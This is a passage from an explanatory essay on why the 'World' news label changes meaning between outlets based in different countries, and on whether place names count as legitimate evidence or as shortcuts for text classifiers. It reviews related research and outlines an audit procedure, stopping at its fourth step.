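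Suppose an outlet has 100 World stories, 25 each about war, elections, disasters and crime, and 90 of them name a foreign country. If each topic has its own vocabulary, a topic word such as "election" can appear in at most 25 of the stories, whereas a list of foreign countries would match 90. The developer does not have to supply that list, because the classifier can learn to associate each country's name with the label separately.

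The country list could still outperform a single word list covering all four topics. The combined list would match all 100 World stories, but also home stories about elections, disasters and crime. Suppose the outlet has 300 of these home stories, filed under other labels, and 30 mention a foreign country. The combined list would then have a recall of 100% but a precision of only 25%, because 100 of its 400 matches are World stories. The country list would have a recall of 90% and a precision of 75%, with 90 correct matches out of 120. Its F1 would be 0.82, against 0.40 for the combined list.

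The ten World stories that name no foreign country might name only a city or a politician, or describe an event whose location is obvious to a reader. A classifier that relies on foreign country names would tend to put these with home stories on the same topic. It would also tend to label the 30 home stories that mention a foreign country as World.

This effect can add to the conflict between outlets. When a developer merges several "World" sections, the combined class covers a wider range of subjects, so each topic word is likely to appear in a smaller share of its stories. Foreign places may still appear in most of the stories, even though the outlets disagree about which places are foreign.

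### What the counts leave out

Each text in the examples has one place and at most one topic, but real stories often name several places. A report on American tariffs against India has no single location, and both outlets might file it under Politics, Business or World. Editors also make exceptions, so few filing rules are as strict as those in the example. Larger models learn some language in earlier training, so they may connect Mumbai with India even if the news data doesn't include both.

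The counts also determine the best rule for a given set of features, but a neural network may learn a different one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In their synthetic data, one feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time, and a second was less reliable but had a much stronger signal in the input. When the difference in strength was large enough, networks relied more on the second feature. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and further layers increased it.

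A country's name is a short, recurring string, but working out whether a story is foreign to its publisher takes several pieces of information. If this makes place names more available, a network could rely on them more than the counts justify. Hermann and colleagues' evidence comes from synthetic data and images, so it applies to news only by analogy. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) also reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label increased. A dominant outlet might therefore make place names both more predictive and easier to learn.

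Training also puts little pressure on a network to look beyond a simple rule that already works. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured this in an ordinary classifier that they trained to detect toxic comments. The learning signal from the majority group, the examples that the shortcut fits, quickly faded. (They propose models that learn to generate the whole text for each label, which keeps the signal from fading.)

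In the unequal pool, the rule "India means World, US means Politics" fits all 800 stories from the American outlet. The remaining loss comes from the 200 Indian stories that the rule gets wrong. A large network could reduce this loss by learning to recognise the Indian outlet or by memorising those 200 stories. Memorising them would bring its training accuracy to 100% but still leave it wrong about the next story from the Indian outlet.

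## What evidence is there that classifiers do this?

The two-outlet example shows when relying on place names would help a classifier, but a real classifier might learn something else. A study of the problem in practice would have to show that a trained classifier relies on place names, and that it does so because its sources disagree about what "World" means. Maheshwari and Raina report both, but only in a footnote. Other researchers have measured parts of the process more carefully, though not with "World" labels from outlets based in different countries.

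### A footnote about "World"

Maheshwari and Raina wanted a classifier whose categories users could choose after training, so their model reads the categories' names instead of identifying categories only by number. An existing language model, which they left unchanged, turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers. A smaller network, RoBERTa, reads this embedding and the names of the candidate categories. It produces a new list of numbers for the text and one for each category, and the classifier picks the category whose list is closest to the text's. During training, Maheshwari and Raina sometimes replaced the correct category name with a synonym to prevent overfitting, where a model does much better on training texts than on new ones.

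Maheshwari and Raina trained their model on 16,000 texts, with 5,000 each from HuffPost, MIND and the New York Times, and 1,000 from the BBC. In a footnote to HuffPost's categories, they say they removed "World" after noticing a strong tendency to overfit. They blame the label's shifting meaning, which they say led the model to rely on "spurious geographical correlations rather than distinct thematic features".

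The people who trained the model were in a good position to notice such a problem, but the footnote doesn't include scores from before and after the change, examples of errors, or a test with altered place names. Overfitting also has many possible causes, and a place-name shortcut doesn't always produce it. In the two-outlet example, the place rule works as well on a random test split as on the training stories. Overfitting would be less surprising if the model had memorised its World stories, or if the new texts came from other outlets.

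The list of training data makes the explanation harder to follow, because only HuffPost has a category that becomes "World", and a label that comes from one outlet cannot change its meaning between outlets. The BBC data has no foreign-news category, Maheshwari and Raina dropped MIND's general and regional news categories, and their New York Times categories run from "Television" to "Economy" without a foreign section. An earlier version of the training set may also have taken "World" from the New York Times, but both outlets are American, so they should count much the same news as foreign.

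A story about a vote in Westminster could still belong under World at HuffPost but under politics at the BBC. However, if the model chose only among the categories in each story's own dataset, the list would show which outlet's rule applied. Only HuffPost's list would include "World", so the model could match both outlets' labels.

Maheshwari and Raina kept the label "World" when they tested the model on AG News, which it had not seen in training. The model was right 63.2% of the time. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model given the same labels, scored 32.1% before they trained it on the same data and 68.7% after.

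A quarter of AG News is labeled World, so little can be inferred about that class from the overall score. The model could have got every World item wrong and about 84% of the other items right, or every World item right and only about 51% of the others. Without a matching score for a model trained with "World", nobody can tell whether removing the label helped. The footnote is a good reason to look for the problem in other datasets, but it does not measure the problem.

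### Business stories that a model labeled "World"

Some older evidence from AG News includes the errors themselves. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, presented a way to group a classifier's mistakes so that those in one group are wrong for the same reason. They define the reason for a prediction by the training examples that influenced it. The influence of a training example z′ on a test example z is roughly how much the loss on z would change if a developer removed z′ and trained the model again. AG News has 120,000 training examples, so retraining without each one is impractical. Wang and colleagues use an estimate instead:

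$$I(z', z) = \nabla_\theta L(z';\theta)^\top H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$$

L is the loss, and its gradient ∇L describes how the loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters θ. H is a matrix that describes how quickly the gradient changes. The result is large and positive when learning from z′ lowers the loss on z, and negative when it raises that loss.

Each test example therefore has 120,000 influence values. Wang and colleagues compress these into 100 numbers that preserve most of the information, then use K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group test examples with similar numbers.

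Wang and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early language model that developers can adapt to classification. The adapted model was right on 93% of the 7,600 AG News test items and wrong on 475. They divided the items into 25 groups and looked at those with at least ten items and no more than 10% accuracy. The nine groups that qualified held 452 items. The model got only 3% of these right, so they made up more than nine-tenths of its errors.

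One group consisted of 45 Business stories that the model had labeled World. Three samples are about rising sales at the British supermarket chain Tesco, the Nigerian Senate's approval of a $1.5 billion claim on Shell, and a strike threat by cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model was "perhaps" labeling any text with a country name as World, but they did not remove the names or otherwise test this.

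That all 45 stories have the same label and the same wrong prediction is weak evidence of a common cause, because the method tends to group such stories anyway. Wang and colleagues show this for a simplified case that considers only the model's last layer. Two examples then tend to fall into the same group when this product is large:

$$(y-p)^\top (y'-p')\; x^\top x'$$

Here y is the recorded label, written as a list of zeros with a single one, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the model's internal representation of the text. The first part compares the two errors and the second compares the two texts. If the model confidently mistakes two Business stories for World, y − p is nearly the same for both, regardless of what misled it.

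The model may have chosen World for the senate vote and the strike because of their subject rather than country names, since both are public affairs and AG News has no politics category. The Tesco story fits the country-name explanation better, because supermarket sales are plainly business and little except "British" and "Britain" suggests a foreign story.

The group is also small, with 45 of the 1,900 Business items in the test set (2.4%). Judging whether country names misled the model requires knowing what share of the Business stories it labeled correctly also name a country. If that share is about the same as in this group, the names explain little.

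Some of the apparent errors may come from arguable labels. A second group held 139 items, nearly all labeled Sci/Tech, and the model predicted Business for 93% of them. The samples include a report on Intel's profits. Wang and colleagues suspect that this group's labels are wrong.

Their method worked better when they knew the cause in advance. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training X-ray from one age group and left the test X-rays unmarked. The model then failed on that age group, and about 80% of the training examples that most harmed those predictions had the mark. A list of the most harmful training examples for the 45 Business stories might show whether those examples were foreign news in general or stories about governments. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a person would still have to work out which feature of the examples was responsible.

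### Foreign news at unseen French outlets

*FrenchNews-7* provides a much larger test of whether a foreign-news label carries over to new outlets. The collection has 87,637 articles from 13 outlets, including national newspapers, magazines, websites, a broadcaster and a regional paper. Its "International" category covers foreign affairs and geopolitics, and "Politique" covers domestic politics. For 72.2% of the articles, a program took the label from the section name in the web address, so "monde", "europe" and "afrique" all became International. A language model labeled the rest.

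The author trained CamemBERT, a French model similar to BERT, on this data and tested it on 300 articles per category from four outlets not in the training set: Libération, BFMTV, Le Nouvel Obs and Franceinfo. The classifier correctly identified 86.7% of the International articles (95% confidence interval 82.4% to 90.1%), but only 51.7% of those labeled "Économie".

The economics category, "Économie", has no clear boundary. The classifier labeled 64 economics articles "Société" (domestic social affairs) and 37 "Politique". A person who read 40 economics articles without seeing the outlet or web address agreed with the outlet's label on only 22 (55%), compared with 82.6% agreement across all seven categories. The classifier's poor recall for Économie may therefore reflect how the outlets file articles more than a weakness of the model.

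On test articles from the 13 training outlets, F1 varied much less from outlet to outlet for International (0.81 to 0.97) than for Économie (0.17 to 0.82). This suggests that a category defined by geography can have a clearer boundary than one defined by subject.

However, all 17 outlets are based in France, so the home country never changed. "Washington" suggests foreign news at Libération just as it does at Le Monde. A classifier could have transferred well to the four new outlets whether it relied entirely on place names or ignored them. The high recall for International therefore doesn't show how much this classifier relied on place names.

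The author also applied Integrated Gradients to 199 articles to examine which words the classifier used. This method moves from a blank input to the real text in 50 small steps and adds up how much each word or piece of a word contributes to the prediction. None of the ten highest-scoring words for any category identified a publisher. The paper's text gives examples for five categories, such as "football" and "psg" for Sport, but the words for International appear only in a chart. The author was looking for traces of the publisher, so a country's name in the International list would have counted as an ordinary topical word.

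The words quoted for Politique, "président", "gouvernement" and "macron", are more telling. At a French outlet, Emmanuel Macron's name is a good sign of domestic politics. A Belgian newspaper would probably file most stories about Macron under foreign news, so the same word would point to the wrong category. The author notes that nobody has validated the categories on French-language media in Belgium, Switzerland, Quebec or Africa. Testing the existing classifier on a Belgian newspaper would change the home country but keep the language largely the same.

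In another check on the same 199 articles, the author blanked out bylines, section headings and publishers' web domains. No category's F1 changed, but the check removed only four tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.004% of the text. The author left in the cities that open many news reports because a city such as Washington is a useful clue to the International category. Those cities are among the first words to blank out when testing for a place-name shortcut.

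*FrenchNews-7* also compares the trained classifier with three language models from 2024 and 2025. The language models received a one-sentence definition of each category but no training on the outlets' labels. The table gives their recall on the four unseen outlets.

| Category | CamemBERT (trained) | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Small 3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | 0.867 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.930 |
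| Politique | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
| Société | 0.810 | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 |
| Économie | 0.517 | 0.462 | 0.453 | 0.383 |
| Average of all seven | 0.799 | 0.753 | 0.772 | 0.778 |

Llama found more of the International articles than CamemBERT did, although it had not learned from the French labels. A short definition apparently conveyed most of what these outlets mean by International. These figures measure recall, so Llama may also have put too many other articles in the category. Giving the language models five or seven labeled examples did not improve their overall scores.

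The task was easier than it would be with a mixed collection, because the outlets all share one home country, which the models could infer from the language and content of the articles. With English-language outlets from several countries, the label "foreign affairs" would not specify which country counts as home.

### Labels that describe the publisher

Stronger evidence that classifiers rely on source cues comes from other labels, such as political bias and reliability. Researchers who study these often rate each publisher and give that rating to all its articles. A classifier can then predict the label by recognising the publisher, without using the content of the article.

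Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, examined 27,327 American news articles labeled left, center or right. Each article's label came from its outlet's rating on AllSides, a website that assesses media bias. The researchers trained six models to predict these labels, and accuracy on a random test split ranged from 78% to 87%. They then retrained only the last layer of each model to name the outlet, and the models did so correctly 54% to 78% of the time.

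This shows that the models' internal representations contain information about the outlet, but the models may not use it. A pretrained language model such as RoBERTa may be able to distinguish the outlets' styles before it learns anything about bias.

Chun and colleagues tested whether cues to an article's source change the political leaning that classifiers predict. They took a sentence or phrase typical of one outlet and placed it at the start of an article from an outlet with a different leaning. For example, "You can unsubscribe at any time" appears in some Politico articles and has nothing to do with politics. The insertions changed the predicted leaning 62% of the time for BERT, 57% for RoBERTa and 53% for a model that represents the article as a network of sentences. The average for the other three models was about 37%.

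Those averages cover only the most effective half of the whole sentences and templates, and the most effective 5% of the shorter stylistic phrases. They show how badly the models can fail, but not how often a randomly chosen phrase would mislead them. Still, the rest of each article stayed the same, so the inserted text must have caused the change. This is more direct evidence of a shortcut than any available for "World".

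Some of the source cues were also place cues, since most USA Today articles in the collection open with a city, such as "WASHINGTON". If replacing the city changed a classifier's prediction, that would not show whether the classifier had used the city as a cue to the source or to the place.

Chun and colleagues also trained models designed to ignore the source, and accuracy fell from about 80% to between 63% and 68%. They attribute the older models' higher accuracy to source cues, but acknowledge that some of the cues they suppressed may carry real information about bias. Because the test labels also came from the publishers, the lower accuracy does not prove that the new models are worse at classifying individual articles.

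*Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* (Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi, 2026) tested classifiers on collections they had not been trained on. Of the four collections, ISOT takes all its genuine articles from Reuters, like the corpus that Verma studied. Kaggle and FakeNewsNet label articles individually, while NELA-GT-2019 gives each article its publisher's reliability rating. The table shows the macro-F1 of a BERT model trained on each collection.

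| Trained on | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on FakeNewsNet | Tested on ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | 0.631 | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | 0.768 | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | 0.999 |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |

The model trained on ISOT was almost perfect on ISOT but nearly useless on other datasets. On Kaggle, its accuracy was 54.8% and its reported macro-F1 was 0.354, exactly what a model with that accuracy would score if it gave every article the same label. About a quarter of the articles in FakeNewsNet are fake, so labeling everything fake would give an accuracy of 25% and a macro-F1 of 0.20. The ISOT model scored 28.5% and 0.224 on that dataset.

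These results fit a model that had learned to recognise Reuters and treated almost everything else as fake. Kishi and colleagues likewise conclude that it mainly learned to distinguish sources. But source cues may not account for the entire drop, because ISOT is mostly about politics and FakeNewsNet mostly about entertainment, and the collections' makers did not all use the same definition of fake news.

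The NELA results complicate the case against publisher-level labels. A model trained only on those labels did better on Kaggle than one trained on Kaggle. When Kishi and colleagues added the NELA articles and labels to the other training sets, macro-F1 rose by an average of 27 points on unfamiliar collections and fell by only 0.7 points on familiar ones.

They credit the size and variety of NELA, which draws on 261 publishers. Because each label covers many publishers, one house style predicts the label much less well than Reuters' style does in ISOT. Variety did not remove the problem, though. The NELA model's score fell from 0.787 on articles from the 2019 collection to 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which followed the same labeling policy but covered 519 publishers.

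Adding more outlets might help less with "World" than with reliability ratings. A reliability rating is supposed to mean the same thing for every publisher, whereas outlets from more countries would bring more rules about what counts as foreign. A classifier that recognises the outlet can also predict its reliability rating, but would need more information to tell its World stories from its others. The bias and reliability studies show that networks use cues about the source that reveal the label, but no one has measured how far they would do so for "World".

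### The missing experiment

None of these researchers trained the same model on outlets with different home countries, both with and without the "World" label. That experiment would need four training sets of equal size. Two would contain outlets from a single country, and two would mix English-language outlets from several countries, such as the United States, Britain and India. In each pair, one set would keep "World" and the other would drop it. The researchers would then test all four models on outlets outside all four training sets.

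Dropping "World" makes the task easier even when the label's meaning is consistent, because the model has one fewer category to confuse with the others. The single-country sets would measure this benefit. If dropping the label improved results on Politics, Business and the other remaining categories by about the same amount in both pairs, the shifting meaning of "World" would not be the cause of the errors. A clearly larger improvement with the mixed outlets would suggest that it was.

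The researchers would also have to train each model several times. *FrenchNews-7* reports that CamemBERT's macro-F1 on unseen outlets varied from 0.786 to 0.816 when it was trained from five random starting points, so a gap of two or three points between single runs could be chance. A larger gap would show that the shifting label does harm, but not that the classifier had come to rely on place names. To test that, the researchers would have to change the places in the test stories and see whether the classifier's predictions changed.

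## If "World" means foreign news, is a place name the wrong evidence?

Suppose someone ran that last test on a British newspaper's story, replacing Hungary with Scotland, and the classifier's prediction changed from World to Politics. An editor at the paper would probably have changed the category too. If "World" means foreign news, a classifier that relies on place names may be doing what its developers wanted, and it would be wrong to call this a shortcut.

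The answer depends on whether the classifier is supposed to predict a story's subject or the section where a publisher would file it.

### The filing decision or the subject

*FrenchNews-7* uses the publisher's filing decision as its target. The paper compares the benchmark's seven categories with Media Topics, the International Press Telecommunications Council's standard list of news subjects. Ten of the list's 17 top-level subjects each correspond to one of the seven categories, but none corresponds to International, which records whether a story is foreign or domestic. On this view, place is legitimate evidence because it is part of what the label records.

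The author also applied a classifier trained on the standard subjects to the French test articles. It put 9.3% of them under "conflict, war and peace", including stories that the benchmark divides between International and Politique. A story's subject is therefore not always enough to identify its section.

Maheshwari and Raina want their classifier to recognise subjects. Because it reads the categories' names, those names have to describe the text. They acknowledge that it could not, for instance, assign marks from 1 to 5. The word "World" has a meaning, but it doesn't specify which country counts as home. If the aim is to recognise subjects, a country's name is only a proxy. It may help a model find stories about a war there, but it will mislead the model when the country is in the news for something else.

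Even if the target is the filing decision, a place name is not enough evidence without the publisher, as the two-outlet example showed. Grunenwald and colleagues, who use AG News in their experiments, assume that an article's content determines its category, which is reasonable for Sports but not for "World".

### Should any single word settle a label?

Researchers have also tried to define spurious correlations in general. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the strictest definition. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by that word alone. In a dataset that met their standard, every label would be equally likely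 given any one word:

$$P(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|Y|}$$

Here x_i is the presence of a word and |Y| is the number of labels. AG News has four labels, so "Hungary" would violate the standard if more than a quarter of the items containing it were labeled World.

Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately, but object to it when the task is meant to test whether a machine understands language. A newspaper sorting its stories has the first, more practical goal. They also exempt from their criticism some strong correlations in their own data, where grammar leaves almost no choice about the answer. A publisher's rule for foreign news could be nearly as strict as those grammatical constraints.

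*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that removing all such correlations would discard useful knowledge. In its example, the sensible default answer to who is president of the United States was Joe Biden when the paper was written, but a mention of 2019 or the television series *The West Wing* would change the answer. "Hungary is foreign" is a similar default for a classifier that serves British readers.

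They also show that balancing a dataset too thoroughly can remove the pattern a classifier is supposed to learn. In the exclusive-or function, the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, so neither input predicts the answer alone. If examples are added until both answers are equally common for every pair of inputs, there is nothing left to learn. The two-outlet example has the same structure, because a story is labeled World exactly when its country differs from the outlet's. Balancing the labels for every pair of outlet and country would remove the filing rules from the data.

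A word can also predict a label without affecting it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with invented restaurant reviews. Suppose half the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and reviewers tend to prefer pizza. If α is the strength of that preference, a pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α is 0.6. Yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review positive.

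A word can also affect the correct label without predicting it by itself. If half the positive reviews and half the negative ones contain a negation, neither "not" nor "delicious" alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either word reverses the sentiment.

The equal pool of American and Indian stories is an example of this second kind. The country alone did not help predict the label, but moving any story to the other country would have reversed its label. Checking whether single words predict labels would therefore miss the role of place.

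### Should changing the place change the answer?

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from what happens when part of a text changes. Let Z be information that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if, for any two values z and z′,

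$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

For example, changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" should not change the predicted sentiment. But the definition doesn't determine what belongs in Z. Veitch and colleagues say that deciding which dependencies are spurious is "a problem-specific judgement" that each analyst must make.

An analyst could put the place in Z if the classifier predicts subjects. If it predicts filing decisions, putting the place in Z would prevent the model from using part of the filing rule. Putting the publisher in Z would not work either, because the model would then have to give the same agency report the same label at every outlet.

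Eisenstein argues that features with a direct effect on the label cause harm only under an extreme form of concept shift, in which the features themselves change meaning. Pooling "World" labels from several countries comes close to this, because "Hungary" then indicates foreign news in some of the data and domestic news in the rest.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish words that are irrelevant to a label from words that are necessary but not enough. They use two probabilities:

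- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text would lose its label if the feature were replaced with something else that fits.
- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would give it the label in question.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. The name "Spielberg" in a film review has a low PS and a low probability of necessity (PN), so a model should ignore it. A negation word often has a high PN but a low PS. A model has to use the negation word, and goes wrong only if it ignores the surrounding words. They therefore reject the view that any reliance on a single feature is bad.

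For "World", the PN depends on how broadly one defines the feature. Suppose a British newspaper files a report on a Hungarian election under World, and "Hungary" is replaced with a random country. If all the others were equally likely, only about one replacement in 200 would be the United Kingdom, so the PN of "Hungary" would be close to zero. If the feature is instead "a foreign place", replacing it means moving the election to Britain, which would change the label, so the PN is close to one. Many World stories therefore get their label only because they involve a foreign place, but the name of the particular country isn't necessary.

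### Recent work puts the purpose first

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) found that machine-learning researchers seldom use that definition. The version of their survey published in 2026 covers 287 papers, and only 12 of them took a causal approach. Most relied on one or more of four other standards. The last column of the table applies each standard to "World".

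| A model should use correlations that... | Papers | Are place names acceptable evidence for "World"? |
|---|---|---|
| hold for new data | 126 | Yes for other outlets in the same country, but not for outlets abroad |
| are relevant to the task | 104 | Yes if the task is to predict the section, but less clearly if it is to predict the subject |
| do no harm | 80 | Not if, for example, Indian readers find their own elections filed as foreign news |
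| a person would use | 53 | Yes, since editors use them |

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious usually depends on what developers or users want, and rarely on the data itself. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise defines the term relative to a task. A correlation can be spurious even if it holds outside the dataset, as the one between waterbirds and watery backgrounds does.

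The list of labels also affects which evidence is relevant. ImageNet, a large image collection, labels a photograph of an angler holding a fish "tench". It has no label for anglers, so only the fish is relevant. AG News also has no politics label, so a story about an election would probably be labeled World whether the election took place in Ohio or Hungary. A model could therefore classify election stories correctly without using the place.

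Newer tools for finding shortcuts still need someone to make this judgement. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tool, a language model proposes patterns in the text, and statistical tests select those that predict a label. An optional filter then removes any pattern that appears in a very large share of a label's examples, because it may be part of the label's definition. In the earlier example where 90 of 100 World stories named a foreign country, the filter might remove "names a foreign country" but keep "Hungary", which would appear in only a few.

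The tool checks whether a classifier uses a pattern by editing the pattern out of a text without changing the correct label. If the place determines the label, no such edit is possible.

Grunenwald and colleagues sort spurious correlations by cause. The label may produce the cue, a hidden factor may influence both, or the selection of examples may link them. In their experiments, the cue's connection to the label varies between training sources, but the genuine relationship between text and label stays the same. "World" does not fit this scheme, because the rule for which articles belong in the category varies.

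### Three sentences about Hungary

The table compares the accounts on three invented sentences. It gives the section in which a British newspaper with Politics, Business and World pages would probably put each one. "After the swap" means with Scotland in place of Hungary.

| Sentence | Section | Section after the swap | Subject | Subject after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in Hungary elected a new parliament on Sunday. | World | Politics | Elections | Elections |
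| Tesco's sales in Hungary rose by 4% last year. | Business | Business | Retail | Retail |
| The British trade minister flew to Hungary for talks on investment. | World or Politics | Politics | Diplomacy | Domestic politics |

The election example separates the two targets most clearly, because a classifier of sections should change its answer after the swap and a classifier of subjects should not. Joshi and colleagues would call the foreign setting necessary for the label World. The standard of Gardner and colleagues can't be applied to this sentence alone, because it concerns how often "Hungary" appears with each label across the whole dataset.

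The AG News model that Wang and colleagues examined labeled a story about Tesco's sales World, which is wrong whichever target the developers choose. A classifier that answered World because of the word "Hungary" would be treating a foreign place as sufficient evidence, but Wang and colleagues did not establish that a country's name caused the model's error.

In the minister's visit, place is more than a proxy for subject, because it determines whether the talks are diplomacy. They would be in Hungary but not in Scotland, so even a classifier of subjects should take the place into account. It is less certain which newspaper section the visit belongs in, since one British paper might file it under World and another under Politics.

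Sentences like these test whether a place name alone can produce a prediction, because the place stays the same while the correct label changes. But other words change too, and that can affect the result. Joshi and colleagues found this when they tested whether a model predicted that one sentence follows from another merely because they share most of their words. On pairs where that shortcut gives the wrong answer, the model was right 93.6% of the time in one test set and 56.2% in another, which also required knowledge of less common grammar. Similarly, a classifier might mislabel the minister's visit because it doesn't recognise the minister's role, regardless of how it uses "Hungary".

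### State the use, then swap the place

"Hungary" is good evidence in some of these cases and misleading in others, depending on how the label, its source and the intended use relate to each other. A developer can check whether place is legitimate evidence by stating what the classifier is for, replacing the place in a typical story, and asking whether the right answer changes. This check does not require a trained model because it does not involve predictions.

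If a British newspaper is sorting agency reports into its own sections, the classifier should use the place name. Changing the location in an election report from Hungary to Scotland changes the correct label from World to Politics. But when a researcher is comparing how much attention newspapers in ten countries give to elections, the same change leaves the correct label as it was, and a classifier that changes its prediction is relying on a shortcut.

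Foreign news is harder to label in an app with readers in several countries. The right label depends on both the place in the story and the reader's country. The same story can be foreign news to a reader in London and domestic news to one in Budapest, so the developer has to supply the reader's country. When such context is missing, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend that a model decline to answer or ask the user.

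The developer should try swapping place names in several kinds of story, since a swap can change the right answer for a story about an election but not for one about a company's sales. If colleagues who agree on how the label will be used still disagree about the right answer after a swap, they need to define the label more precisely before anyone tests a model on it.

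## How can an audit find a label that changes meaning between sources?

After deciding what a classifier is for, a developer must check whether the labels suit that purpose. They can do this with an audit before training the final model. The audit has five steps, starting with record-keeping and ending with small test models.

### Step 1: Record each source's home country and rules

The auditor lists every outlet, the country it treats as domestic, and what each of its labels covers. The list should include all of an outlet's labels, since an outlet without a politics section has to file election stories under another label.

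An auditor may have to infer an outlet's home country. Katz, Gonen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, studied 142 local newspapers for Taboola, a company that recommends articles on news sites. Taboola had no record of where the papers were based, so the researchers assigned each one to the city and state where most of its website's visitors were. This method could assign an international site to the wrong country if most of its readers are abroad. An auditor can check the inferred country by looking up which section the outlet used for stories about an election there.

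Few outlets publish their rules for assigning articles to sections, but their web addresses reveal some of them. *FrenchNews-7* grouped the section names in its articles' addresses into 13 families. All 13 outlets had an international section, but only five had a regional one. The paper then defined 74 rules for converting section names into the benchmark's labels. A collection from several countries would need separate rules for each outlet.

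If a dataset omits the outlets' names, as AG News does, the auditor has to recover them from the original corpus. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) explains why sources matter for data extracted from scientific papers. When independent sources report the same quantity, the correct values outnumber a random error. But a systematic error can become the majority, and then no purely statistical method can distinguish it from the truth. Detecting it requires outside knowledge, such as where each value came from.

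### Step 2: Compare the labels of the same event

The most direct evidence that outlets follow different filing rules is the same news agency report appearing under different labels. *FrenchNews-7* used a method that could find such reports when it checked for overlap between its training and test articles. To find lightly edited copies, it searched for rare 12-word sequences near the start of each article and measured how many five-word sequences two articles shared. It found 16 likely cases among 2,100 test articles. An auditor could use the same method to match reports across outlets, but would need to do so before anyone removes duplicates from the dataset, since the duplicates are the evidence.

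The auditor then sorts the matched reports by place and compares their labels. Since the texts are nearly identical, differences in coverage cannot explain differences in labels. Occasional mistakes would produce scattered disagreements, but if the outlets follow different rules, most reports about Indian politics will be labeled Politics at the Indian outlet and World at the American one.

However, shared reports may not be typical, because newspapers probably rely on agencies more for foreign news than for domestic politics, which their own reporters cover. The next step therefore uses all the stories.

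### Step 3: Measure the link between place and label within each source

The table uses the two invented outlets again, each of which files only its own country's stories under Politics. The odds ratio compares the odds that a story about India is labeled World with the same odds for a story about the United States.

| Stories | India, World | India, Politics | US, World | US, Politics | Odds ratio |
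|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal pool | 240 | 140 | 60 | 560 | 16 |
| American outlet in that pool | 240 | 0 | 0 | 560 | Infinite |
| Indian outlet in that pool | 0 | 140 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal pool | 150 | 350 | 150 | 350 | 1 |

For the unequal pool, the calculation is:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{240 \times 560}{140 \times 60} = 16$$

The word "India" is linked perfectly to the World label in the American outlet and perfectly in the opposite direction in the Indian one. This reversal is what an audit needs to find. An auditor who looked only at the pool would miss it and conclude that "India" is a strong sign of World. The equal pool hides the reversal completely, because its odds ratio is 1, which means no link.

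Real outlets make exceptions, so their odds ratios would be less extreme. The auditor would look for ratios clearly above 1 in some outlets and clearly below 1 in others. They would ignore places with only a few stories, because chance can produce a large ratio there.

Averaging the outlets can also hide the reversal. The usual method is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares stories within each source s and then combines the results:

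$$\text{OR}_{\text{MH}} = \frac{\sum_s a_s d_s / n_s}{\sum_s b_s c_s / n_s}$$

Here a, b, c and d are the four counts in the order of the table, and n is the source's total. Larson and Leach used this method on the tobacco documents. Pages whose labels they had corrected had 1.66 times the odds of having a near-copy in the training data, compared with correctly labeled pages. The odds ratio was 0.98 within categories, so the apparent link came from the mix of categories.

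For the unequal pool, the same formula gives 168/42, or 4, which matches neither outlet's ratio. The auditor therefore needs to see the two ratios separately.

Recoding the places as "home" or "foreign" relative to each outlet also helps. In the example, both outlets then label every foreign story World and every home story Politics, so the reversal disappears. This would show that the outlets share a rule and differ only in their home country. If the reversal remained, it would need another explanation, such as a missing politics section.

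Counting place names will miss the locations of many stories. Katz and colleagues studied 2,327 articles that editors had tagged as local. A program that looked for the newspaper's city or state by name found only 41% of them, because others mentioned only a local team, landmark or politician. Looking up the people and organisations in a database raised this to 63%, and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, found 79%. Countries may be easier to detect than American cities, but an auditor should still check a sample by hand.

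*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) treats this kind of check as a test of discriminant validity, meaning a test of whether labels correlate too closely with something they are not supposed to measure. None of the study's interviewees reported running one. For "World", the test makes sense only after the developer has decided whether place is part of what the label should record.

### Step 4: Ask people to relabel a sample without seeing the outlet

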